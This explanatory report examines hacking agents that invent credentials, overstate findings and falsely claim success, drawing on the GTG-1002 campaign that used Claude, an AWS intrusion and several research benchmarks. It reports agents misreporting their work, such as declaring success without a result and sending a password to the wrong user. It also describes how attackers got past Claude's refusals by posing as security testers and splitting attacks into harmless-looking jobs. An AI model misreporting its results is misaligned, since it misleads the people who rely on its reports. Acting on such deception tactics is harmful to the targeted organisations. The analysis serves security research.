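# False findings, invented credentials and false claims of success by autonomous hacking agents

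## How a hacking agent works and what counts as a false claim

A hacking agent is a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next) that plans, runs security tools and reads their output in a loop. Some companies use these agents to find weaknesses in their own systems, while criminals and spies use them to attack other people's. In both settings, the agents sometimes report weaknesses that do not exist, present passwords that do not work, or claim break-ins that never happened. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign of September 2025 made the problem widely known. These false claims matter because autonomous agents are meant to save human labour, and somebody has to check what they report.

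### The vocabulary

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of AI systems built for penetration testing, defines the practice as an authorised simulated attack on a computer system. The tester gathers information about the target, analyses it for weaknesses and then tries to exploit them. A manual test takes an average of 80 hours, according to a figure from the security company Rapid7 cited in *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

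A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. An exploit is the method or code that uses the flaw. A vulnerability often can't be exploited on a particular system. For example, a server may run a version of a program with a well-known flaw that an attacker can't reach because the owner switched off the affected feature. A credential is a username, password, key or token that gets its holder past a login.

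A finding is a claim, by an agent or a person, that a specific system has a specific weakness. A false finding is one that turns out to be wrong when somebody tests the target. Findings often come with a proof of concept, which is a script or request meant to show that an attacker can exploit the weakness. A script can run without error and print "success" without showing this.

Designers of test systems hide a secret string, called a flag, in the system and treat its recovery as proof that the agent broke in. Real company networks have no flags, so the evidence has to come from a person who repeats the attack or from a validator. A validator is a check outside the agent's control that accepts a claimed exploit only if a measurable effect occurs.

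A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, which some papers call a framework or harness, is the software around the model that turns its text into commands, returns the results to the model, stores notes and determines when to stop. It may run one model or divide the work among several, with one planning, another executing and a third summarising.

### One turn of the loop

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of errors in agents of all sorts, write the loop down as equations. They distinguish the true state of the environment, $s_t$, which the agent never sees whole, from the agent's belief state, $b_t$, its working picture of that environment. Given a goal $g$, a turn then produces a plan $p$, an action $a$, an observation $o$ and an updated memory $m$:

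$$p_t = \Phi(b_t, g) \qquad a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$$

$$o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t) \qquad m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

Of these four equations, only the one for the observation includes the true state, so that step is the agent's only contact with the target.

Suppose an agent is testing a small shop's web server with the owner's permission. It plans to look for a forgotten backup of the configuration file, since such files often contain the database password. The plan can already introduce an error if it assumes something nobody has observed, such as that the shop runs a particular program.

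The model then writes a command and the scaffold runs it. Commands need details such as an address, a file name or a user name. If the model lacks one, it may make up a plausible one, and Lin and colleagues list such fabricated parameters among the typical execution errors. The error can be small. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on office, web and programming tasks, gives the example of an agent that tries to click button "339" when the button's identifier is "a339".

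The target's raw output is the only part of the turn that the model does not write, but the scaffold may shorten it. Peng and colleagues describe a system, AutoPentest, that keeps only the first 3,000 and last 3,000 characters of any output over 30,000 characters, so if the shop's password were in the middle, the model would never receive it.

Next the model has to interpret what it did receive. The server has answered with a success code and a page of text. The page may be the configuration file, or the server may send the same page in reply to every request, as some servers do even when the requested file does not exist. The observation function above includes the belief state $b_t$, so how the agent interprets an ambiguous page depends partly on what it already expected to find.

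It then writes the note "database password found in backup file". Two of the systems that Peng and colleagues review, SickHackShark and Tinyctfer, require the model to take a note as soon as it discovers a credential. This is because long sessions overflow the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once, and early discoveries drop out. Note-taking is a sensible remedy, but it preserves mistaken findings just as reliably as correct ones.

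The agent next plans to log in to the database with the password in its note. By now the page that might have exposed the mistake may have left the context window, so the agent has only the note to work from. Lin and colleagues describe treating memory as accurate without validating it as a failure in its own right. Shen and colleagues warn of a similar problem in penetration tests, where unchecked output from one stage can carry errors into later ones.

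A failed login should correct the mistake, and sometimes does, but it is ambiguous too. The password may be wrong, the account may be locked, or a firewall may be in the way. The equations of Lin and colleagues also include a reward, which is objective feedback from the environment after each action. In a test with a flag, the scoring can provide that reward. On a live network, the agent gets no such feedback and has to judge its success from its own reading of the output.

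### Four kinds of false claim

Sticking with the shop, here are four false things that the agent might report (all invented):

1. Content made up without a source: "The administrator's password is Winter2024", when no file or reply from the server contained that string.
2. Real output misread: "The backup file is exposed", when the server had returned its ordinary error page.
3. A real result overstated: "Confidential price list obtained", when the list was on the shop's public website.
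4. Completion declared without the result: "Database compromised, task complete", when every login had failed.

Invented credentials count as made-up content, and so does a real password that the model altered when recalling it. A reviewer can catch either one by searching the tool output for the string and not finding it. A misreading is different because the correct answer is in the log. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do legal work, makes the same distinction by separating errors in calling a tool from "observation misuse", as when the tool returns a case dated 2018 and the model reads 2008.

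Overstatement is harder to identify. The shop's price list is real and the agent did download it, so running the attack again would only confirm that. To judge whether the agent overstated the finding, the reviewer has to know what the data is worth and who could already see it.

False claims of success are well documented. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) quotes an agent's report from a hacking exercise, "The Python script has successfully reconstructed the flag," but the flag was invalid. One of the two models analysed tended to present its wrong conclusions under headings for goal, method, tool and result, which made them look more trustworthy than they were. Zhang and colleagues describe a case with worse consequences, in which an office agent had to send login details to a user named Mark Johnson. The agent's click on Johnson's name failed, so the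 screen still showed the conversation with another user, Mike Chen. The agent continued as though the click had worked and sent Johnson's password to Chen.

An agent that scans the shop's server, misses a vulnerability and stops has failed at its job, but it has not made a false claim. If it reports that the server is secure, however, it has claimed more than a scan that found nothing can show. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish actions based on fabricated or misperceived information from wrong actions in general, which may come from ignorance or poor planning.

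The distinction between the true state $s_t$ and the agent's belief state $b_t$ helps separate deliberate deception from other false claims. An honest mistake is a statement that fits the belief state but is false in the true state. A lie would also contradict the belief state and be meant to mislead the reader. A bluff falls between the two, because the belief state leaves the matter open and the model makes a claim anyway. The same sentence about the administrator's password could be any of the three.

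A transcript often cannot establish whether a false claim was deliberate or a mistake, because it records text and not what the model believed. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question, since it is more text from the same source. Even a full log may not match what the model saw. If the scaffold saved all of a long output but passed the model only the beginning and end, a false claim about the missing middle will look deliberate to a later reader. Sometimes a transcript contains strong evidence, such as a written remark that a password is a placeholder followed by a report that presents it as genuine. Without such evidence, it is safer to classify the claim by what is wrong with it and leave the motive open.

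### Why models produce such claims

Researchers call a language model's confident, plausible falsehoods "hallucinations". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of them, with one part for each of the two main stages of training.

The first stage, pretraining, fits the model to a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with an easier-looking task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. They prove that

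$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the rate at which it missorts statements ("iiv" for "is it valid"), $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are. When wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones and calibration is good, the last two terms are small. A model that cannot tell true from false on some subject must then also generate falsehoods about it. Spelling has patterns and is learnable. Birthdays have none. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors at all.

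The password on a shop's server is like a birthday in this sense, but a worse case, because it should not be in the training text at all. The theorem concerns what pretrained models generate, whereas a hacking agent can also search for the password. The result therefore carries over only when the search fails or the answer is no longer in the context window. The model then still produces fluent text, with a likely-looking string in place of the real password. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, also considers a question that hacking agents face, which is what an encrypted message says. There may be no feasible way to compute the answer, and "I don't know" is a valid reply.

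The second part of the account is that scoring discourages models from answering "I don't know". Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, which beats the zero for abstaining however small $p$ is. The 2025 version examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error would make a guess worthwhile only when the model is more than $t$ confident. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points.

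Kalai and colleagues support this with an experiment on 4,326 factual questions and four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two inconsistent. Wrong answers fell for all four models, but so did correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. The questions were short trivia, not hacking tasks, but the same incentive to guess applies when a hacking test checks only for the right flag, because a wrong flag is penalized no more than an empty submission.

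Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and so rate a plausible fabrication higher than an admission of ignorance.

Researchers disagree about whether these errors can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, as well as evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues (2025) dispute that hallucination is inevitable, arguing that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else. This is true, but such a system couldn't carry out an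 attack, so the example shows that abstention is possible without showing that an agent can explore an unfamiliar network and make no false claims about it.

### Valid rate

To compare agents, one needs a number for how much of what they report is real. The usual one is the valid rate:

$$\text{valid rate} = \frac{\text{findings that reviewers confirm as real}}{\text{findings submitted}}$$

Suppose a network contains 100 vulnerabilities. One agent submits 5 findings and reviewers confirm all 5, so its valid rate is 100%. A second agent submits 50 and reviewers confirm 40, so its valid rate is 80%. The first agent has the higher valid rate, but most owners would rather have hired the second because it found 40 of the vulnerabilities and the first found only 5.

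The formula for the valid rate leaves out missed vulnerabilities. Calculating the share an agent missed would require knowing how many vulnerabilities exist, and on a live network nobody knows that number. An agent can also raise its valid rate by not reporting findings it is unsure about.

The valid rate does reflect the burden on reviewers. If every check takes an hour, reviewers spend an hour and a quarter per real finding at a valid rate of 80%, and ten hours at 10%. Ten hours is probably an underestimate, since a reviewer who fails to reproduce an attack has to rule out their own mistakes before calling the finding false.

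## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, September 2025

Most of what the public knows about the GTG-1002 campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, gave the group behind the campaign the label GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets Claude write and run programs. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days investigating and banning accounts, and published its report in November.

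The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, exploiting weaknesses, testing passwords and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

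Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team (its unit for studying dangerous capabilities), explained why at a congressional hearing that December, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He cited the network the attackers used to hide themselves, their choice of targets, and their working hours, which matched the Chinese working day, including the lunch break.

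### How the attackers divided the work

The attackers built their scaffold mostly from ordinary open-source security tools. They connected these to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving language models access to other software. A person entered a target, and the scaffold had Claude split the attack into small technical jobs for sub-agents, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing credentials. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Splitting up the attack also helped deceive Claude, because each job looked harmless by itself.

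It may also have made some errors more likely, though Anthropic does not suggest this. A sub-agent told to pick out the valuable documents from a set has little information about the organisation they came from, and so has little basis for judging whether a document is secret.

Claude also kept running notes in text files, listing the services it had found, the credentials it had harvested and the data it had taken. The notes let an operation resume after an interruption or pass from one operator to another. Anthropic saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams. Anyone who took over an intrusion from these notes relied on Claude's own account of how well it had gone.

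### The false claims

Anthropic reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". For example, it said Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries. According to Anthropic, the attackers therefore had to validate all claimed results carefully, and these errors remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

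Presenting public information as a discovery clearly overstates a finding, but the credentials are harder to classify. A password that doesn't work may be invented, but it may also be a real one that its owner has changed or that belongs to a different system. Anthropic's use of the word "fabricated" suggests that its staff looked for such strings in the logs and found no source, but the company published no example that a reader could check.

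Anthropic's accounts differ on how often this happened. The full report describes frequent overstatement and occasional fabrication. In Anthropic's summary post of the same title (2025), Claude "occasionally" hallucinated credentials or passed off public information as secret, which makes the overstatement occasional too. In written testimony a month later, Graham said the models "frequently hallucinated", and his examples were false credentials and, as a new addition, claims of success "when in reality it had not" succeeded. These changes may just be loose drafting, but they are also what one would expect if the company had noticed the problem without counting it, so neither "occasionally" nor "frequently" is a reliable measure of how often it happened.

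### The human gates and their times

Anthropic says a person had to approve Claude's move from reconnaissance to active exploitation and its use of harvested credentials for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised system to others on the same network. Anthropic says a person also made the final decisions about which stolen data to take out and keep. In its summary post, it estimates perhaps four to six human decisions per campaign, so some of these kinds of decisions probably came up more than once.

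Anthropic published worked examples, with times, for the first and third of these gates. In the exploitation example, Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. It wrote an exploit, tested it and produced a report. A person read the findings and approved the attack. Claude then broke in and explored the internal network. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the person's took two to ten minutes.

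In the other example, Claude logged in to a database with harvested credentials, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and wrote a summary. This took two to six hours. A person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the final list of data to take.

The ratios follow from simple division:

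| Example | Claude's time | Human time | Ratio, shortest times | Ratio, longest times | Widest possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 30 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 6 to 1 up to 120 to 1 |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 24 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 6 to 1 up to 72 to 1 |

Anthropic does not say whether longer runs got longer reviews. If they did, Claude worked for 18 to 30 minutes per minute of human review, and the person contributed 3 to 5% of the combined time. The pairing that implies the least autonomy, a ten-minute review of a one-hour run, lowers the ratio to 6 to 1 and raises the human share to 14%.

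The timing of the human checks matters as well as their length. In the exploitation example, the approval came in the middle, so Claude's hours include work inside the network that nobody had seen when giving approval. In the database example, the review came last, after Claude had created the hidden account and downloaded the data, so a mistake at the first step could have affected hours of later work before anyone reviewed it.

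Anthropic gives no times for the credential approval step. It says only that operators reviewed harvested credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. This is unfortunate, because this was the step where a person was most likely to come across an invented password.

### Approving and checking

Reviewers probably could not have carefully validated all of Claude's results in the time they had. Claude catalogued hundreds of services and endpoints on the targets' networks, and a reviewer with ten minutes to check 200 entries would have three seconds for each.

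The reviewer did not need to check all 200, because approving an exploit only requires knowing that one exploit works. Ten minutes may be plenty for that if the evidence is good. The database example is more troubling because nobody can check in 20 minutes how a model has sorted a large body of stolen records, except by sampling a few of them. Finding out whether a "secret" is already public also means searching for it somewhere else.

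Software may have done much of the checking, which would explain how the reviews could be short despite the need for careful validation. Anthropic's description of the scaffold supports this, since Claude tested harvested credentials against internal systems and recorded which systems each one unlocked. A made-up password should fail that test without human review.

The attackers used callbacks to check whether exploits worked. In a callback, the exploit tries to make the victim's server contact an outside address that the attacker controls. A request arriving at that address shows that the exploit affected the server. Because the request comes from the target, a model cannot produce this evidence just by writing text. Without the request, the model's claim of success has no support, however confident its report.

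Anthropic reports that Claude itself analysed the responses to decide whether a flaw was exploitable, and does not say whether the scaffold ever overrode Claude's judgement. This check would be a validator only if the agent did not control the result.

These checks would also catch only some of the errors. A login test exposes a credential that doesn't work, and checking for a callback exposes an exploit that does nothing, but neither shows whether a document is public. If this reconstruction is right, software rejected most of the bad credentials, and people had to deal with the overstated discoveries. Much of the validation would then have used computing time, within the hours that Anthropic counts as Claude's work.

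A rival explanation is that people did more checking than the two examples show. Anthropic puts human involvement at 10 to 20% of total effort. If effort means time, a four-hour run by Claude would imply 27 to 60 minutes of human work, but the exploitation example allows for ten minutes at most. Operators could have spent the remaining time validating Claude's results. An operator who tried a password by hand from another computer would leave no trace in Claude's logs, and Anthropic does not explain how it measured the human share. But effort may not mean time. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the 10 to 20% were tasks in which operators reviewed Claude's outputs and directed the models, which sounds like a count of tasks.

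Graham's testimony supports the view that people did some of the checking. He said that hallucination forced human operators to spend more time on validation, which limited the operation's effectiveness. He listed the need for human approval as a separate limitation. He was right to separate them, because an operator can approve a step without checking the results behind it, and the times in Anthropic's examples are for approval.

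The operators may also have accepted bad results that later caused break-ins to fail. Most of the roughly 30 attempts did fail, but large companies and government ministries are hard targets for anyone. Anthropic also detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity and began closing accounts. We therefore can't tell from the low success rate how much the false claims hurt the campaign.

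### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic did not publish how many claims Claude made or how many were false, so nobody can calculate how often its claims were false. It also did not estimate how much time the attackers lost to false leads. It published no transcripts, so readers who want to see the text of an agent's inventions have to turn to a different intrusion, which a third party documented that November.

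Anthropic also did not say who caught the errors. It wrote only that some discoveries "proved to be publicly available information". The operators may have noticed at a review gate, in which case the false claims wasted their time. Or Anthropic's own analysts may have noticed weeks later, in which case the attackers may never have known, and may have passed worthless documents to their superiors as secrets. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the campaign, and the company does not describe how they checked its output.

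Some of this information was reasonable to withhold, because transcripts of real espionage could expose the victims and help imitators. A count of the bad credentials could have been published without either risk.

### The dispute over the 80 to 90%

Outside researchers were sceptical of the autonomy figure. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. He complained that everyone else had to deal with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had not invented anything new. Ars Technica asked what use the automation was when so few of the attacks succeeded, and whether more traditional methods would have done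 better.

heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports two further objections. The security researcher Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt". Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let other defenders look for the same attackers on their own systems.

Tentler's experience and Anthropic's account are easier to reconcile than he suggested. The attackers got around the stonewalling by lying to the model, and Anthropic's own report describes the hallucinations he called "acid trips". Failures also mattered less to the attackers than they do to most users. A spy with 30 targets can discard bad results and move on, while a professional tester who reports an invented vulnerability embarrasses himself in front of a client. Anthropic's admission that the model made up passwords is more believable because a company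 that only wanted to advertise its product would be unlikely to volunteer it, but the admission doesn't make the percentage more believable.

I think Beaumont's complaint about the missing indicators is more serious, because without them the public has only the account of the company whose product was involved.

The percentage is also vague because the sources define it differently. The full report gives it as a share of "tactical" work. Anthropic's summary post gives it as a share of the whole campaign, which would include choosing the targets and building the scaffold, both of which people did. Graham's testimony gives it as a share of campaign tasks. A count of tasks can give a routine scan the same weight as the decision to break into a ministry.

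Anthropic says it confirmed the 80 to 90% figure by analysing the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity. Its summary post first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower speed is too fast for a person at a keyboard, so it is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show whether the work was any good. An agent that spends an hour trying to use a password it invented generates requests as quickly as one that is making progress, and both hours would count towards the 80 to 90%.

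Graham's remark about lunch breaks also raises doubts about how much the agents could do alone. If their activity dropped when the operators went to lunch, the agents were not getting far without human help. But Graham did not say whether Claude's activity dropped too, or whether only the human instructions stopped while Claude kept working.

His testimony is the closest Anthropic has come to answering the critics, although he did not address them directly. He repeated the 80 to 90% figure as an estimate and added another, that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. This is much the same claim, since ten of eleven workers is 91%. He conceded that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques, which was Beaumont's first point. He also told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic had collected the indicators and taken steps to share them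 with partners, including other AI companies. The public still can't use them to check Anthropic's account, although those partners may be able to.

The figure is plausible as a rough count of actions, but it doesn't show that the campaign could have run without people. The gates and the false credentials are both reasons to think it couldn't have.

### Threat reports from 2026

Later reports by AI companies have added little to the finding about fabrication. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mostly cover scams and covert influence operations, so they offer no close comparison.

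The headline findings in Google's reports on hacking describe what attackers gain from AI and don't measure how often the agents were wrong. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. The May edition (2026) described a move towards industrial-scale use. By September, Google was reporting autonomous agents that stole credentials and extorted victims with minimal human involvement, according to OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), a machine-written summary.

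In June, Anthropic revisited GTG-1002 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100, although it used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to how the group chained the techniques together through an agent.

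They do not include the fabricated results in that explanation, and their score has no obvious way to account for them. The score adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact, so an agent that invented half its credentials could in principle score as high as a reliable one. They also caution that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

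*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, is the fullest later account. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to criminals, political activists and other spies. In its discussion of these hacking operations, it does not repeat, quantify or withdraw the finding about fabrication. The report therefore leaves open whether false claims are still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

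But it does describe how several attackers checked their results. One Russian-speaking criminal group had a workflow that re-tested its agents' findings for working access and added only the viable ones to its report. A French-speaking activist had sub-agents vet findings from different AI models. A Chinese-speaking group told its agents to require evidence when they searched for flaws in network equipment, and tested the resulting exploits on laboratory copies of the products. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters tested stolen keys and logins before using or selling them.

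Some of these checks would have been necessary even if the attackers' agents had stopped making things up. The ShinyHunters affiliates collected keys from 1.8 million Android apps, and they would have had to test them because many keys in old apps have probably been replaced by their owners. The demand for evidence and the second opinions from other models are better evidence that some attackers did not trust an agent's conclusions, because they guard against bad reasoning as well as stale data. They don't show how often the agents were wrong.

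Anthropic notes that people remained heavily involved in these operations, choosing targets, reviewing the results and making money from them. But the software now did some of the re-testing that GTG-1002's operators may have done by hand, and an error that a script catches in seconds limits an agent's autonomy much less than one that needs a person.

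## Invented identifiers in an AWS break-in, November 2025

On 28 November 2025, an intruder took over a company's account on Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), by two researchers at the cloud security software company Sysdig, includes several values from the attack that a language model apparently made up. Anthropic, by contrast, published none of the non-working credentials that Claude produced for GTG-1002.

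### Administrator access in eight minutes

The intruder started with a working access key that the company had left in publicly readable storage. The key's user could view much of the account and change the code of Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. One of these functions had administrator permissions, so the intruder rewrote it to create new keys for an existing administrator.

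The first attempt targeted a user called adminGH, who had no administrator rights. A later attempt, eight minutes after the theft of the first key, targeted a user called frick, who had them. The intruder then copied stored secrets and internal data, ran AI models at the company's expense and rented a powerful machine at $32.77 an hour, before losing access after an hour and 51 minutes.

Brucato and Clark count 19 compromised identities, made up of five users and 14 sessions in which the intruder temporarily took on a role (a named set of permissions). The count is fair because AWS treats each session as a separate identity, but the sessions involved only six roles, so the intruder controlled 11 distinct users and roles.

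### The invented values

Every AWS account has a 12-digit number. A company often has several accounts, and a default role lets its main account administer the others. The intruder tried to take on this role, and others with similar names, in one account after another. The requests included the company's own account numbers and three that did not belong to it: 123456789012, 210987654321 and one beginning 653711.

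The first number is a stock placeholder in AWS tutorials, and the second is a natural choice for another placeholder. Such numbers would appear many times in a model's training data, but a person who forgot to edit a copied script would send them too. Brucato and Clark say the third may belong to a real account outside the company. If so, the account could be the intruder's, another victim's or a stranger's, and the number would be weak evidence of invention.

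The other invention was a GitHub repository (an online code store) under Anthropic's name. A script for setting up a rented machine to train AI models tried to download training code from this repository, which does not exist. The script's author, whether a person or an AI, had allowed for a failed download by telling the machine to continue anyway.

Later lines tried to start a training program from the folder that the download should have filled. If the script ran as published, the training would have failed, but the web server that gave the intruder a way back in would still have started. The function that launched the machine also had "success" hardcoded in its closing message, and nothing in the published part made that message depend on whether training began. Brucato and Clark do not say whether the script ever ran. The intruder did rent a machine of the same type, but shut it down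 after five minutes for unknown reasons.

### Why the errors cost so little

AWS checks every request to take on a role and refuses those that are not allowed, so nobody had to check the account numbers by hand. If the intruder tried each of the three role names once with each of the three account numbers, AWS refused nine requests. The break-in didn't depend on those numbers, because the whole route to administrator access was within the account the intruder had already entered.

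HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* gives the AI too much credit by suggesting that such errors might have slowed a human, while the AI "simply iterated past them". A person can also ignore nine error messages, and the intruder's more sensible guesses, such as roles named "admin" and "Administrator", failed in the same way.

Suppose an agent working for a professional tester invents an account number and writes in its final report, "The stolen key also opens account 123456789012." If the agent had used that number in a request to AWS, the request would have failed in a moment. A report has no such automatic check, so the client has to find out whose account it is and try to repeat the access, which takes perhaps an afternoon.

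The request is worse in one way, because an invented number may belong to somebody, in which case the agent is trying to break into a stranger's account. The third number shows that this is a real possibility. AWS also logged the failed requests, which became some of Sysdig's best evidence that the intruder had used AI.

### How strong the evidence is

AWS has not confirmed that the intruder used AI. In the statement quoted in Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026), AWS blamed misconfigured storage and said its own services were unaffected, but did not mention AI.

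Brucato and Clark infer the use of AI from traces, most of which have another possible explanation. The intruder named one session "claude-session", but anyone can choose that name, and the intruder was also trying to access Claude models through the company's account, so the name may describe the goal. The intruder gained administrator access in eight minutes, but Brucato and Clark note that the route is documented, and someone with a prepared script could have been just as fast.

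The code is better evidence. It has thorough error handling and comments in Serbian, one of which translates as "try to create access for another user". That fits a script that a person or a model revised on the spot after the attempt on adminGH. The missing repository is even harder to explain without a language model, because people who reuse old scripts usually copy addresses that once worked. Together, these traces make it likely that the attacker used a model.

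The invented identifiers don't show how much the model did alone. Brucato and Clark write that the intruder used models to "make real-time decisions", but AWS's log records requests, not who composed them. An agent running in a loop would leave much the same log as a person pasting a chatbot's code into a terminal. Their timeline lists nothing between minute 11 and minute 58, which could mean that a person stopped to think or just that the summary left something out. The case is therefore good evidence about errors in AI-written attack code, but it may not involve a hacking agent.

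Sysdig has a commercial interest in the story, since the same post promotes its detection products and urges companies to detect attacks as they happen. This is more reason to doubt its interpretation than the account numbers, which come from AWS's log. The post also lists 18 internet addresses that the intruder used, although 14 belong to VPN services that hide the user's location. Critics faulted Anthropic's report for lacking this kind of detail. Brucato and Clark predict that hallucinations will become rarer in such attacks, but give no data to support this.

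### Correcting invented names

The intruder's script relied on AWS to reject invented values. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to repair them before a command runs. The agent attacks test machines through Metasploit, a library of ready-made attack modules. Each module has a long name, and a model that gets one word wrong names a module that doesn't exist. When Li and colleagues asked a model for a way to list a server's user names, it gave a name ending in "openssh_user_enum". The real module's name ends in "ssh_enumusers", and the module is in a different branch of the library.

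Li and colleagues treat such inventions as one of the two main obstacles to automated testing, the other being poor memory. Their correction step uses a list of 3,253 valid modules. The software takes the last part of the name that the model wrote, because this usually preserves what the model was trying to do, and compares it with the last part of every name on the list. It scores each pair by

$$\text{sim}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{d(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

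where $d(x,y)$ is the number of single-character changes that turn $x$ into $y$, and $|x|$ and $|y|$ are their lengths. A ten-character name that is two changes away from a real one of the same length scores 0.8. The software substitutes the module with the highest score and fills in any missing settings.

The method always returns a real module, but sometimes the wrong one. Li and colleagues tested it on 78 invented names and counted a correction only if the new module could run and did what the model had intended. They report a success rate of 51.95%, which matches 40 out of 77 but no whole number out of 78, so one name may have been left out. Matching on similarity alone had a success rate of 38.46%.

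In live attacks, the model invented 16 of 53 module names and the software recovered 10 of them. The 53 must be a subset of the calls, because the full system succeeded in 59 runs and each needed at least one module. Li and colleagues do not say how they chose them. Their comparison of whole runs is more informative:

| Correction step | Memory of past commands | Successful runs out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
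| On | On | 59 (84.29%) |
| Off | On | 50 (71.43%) |
| On | Off | 46 (65.71%) |
| Off | Off | 38 (54.29%) |

The agent succeeded in nine fewer runs without the correction step and 13 fewer without the memory, so inventing names was a smaller problem than lacking a record of which commands had already failed. Even without correction, it succeeded in 50 runs because it could try another module after a command failed.

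The test was also easy, because the target was a single machine designed to be broken into, and where an attack needed a password, the agent had a short word list that included the right one. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models invent names.

The method works because a complete list of valid names exists. The AWS intruder probably had a similar list of account numbers, since Brucato and Clark think the intruder had listed the company's accounts. A scaffold that checked each number against that list would have dropped all three that did not belong to the company without sending a request. An attacker generally has to try passwords, however, because there is no list of valid ones to check them against.

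### Passwords on test networks

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how agents mishandle passwords. Happe and Cito had an agent attack a simulated company network, using one OpenAI model, o1, to plan the attack and another, GPT-4o, to carry out the tasks. In six two-hour runs, an average of 35.9% of the agent's commands were invalid, yet it took over at least one user account in every run.

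Happe and Cito attribute this to self-repair. When a tool rejects a command with a clear message, the model can usually fix it. Other errors got past the tool's first check, and many involved password hashes, the scrambled forms in which systems store or transmit passwords. A cracking program tries likely passwords until one produces the same hash. With one such program, 32 of 34 attempts failed because the hash was invalid or in the wrong format. Sometimes the agent had supplied placeholder text for the reader to replace with the hash.

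The planner sometimes sent the second model a task to crack a particular user's hash without including the hash. The second model kept no memory of earlier tasks, so it searched the disk for a copy or captured the hash again. This is close to misremembering a credential, but it usually wasted time rather than producing a false claim. In one run, the agent obtained a hash that no program could read, captured it again in the right format, cracked it and confirmed the password by logging in.

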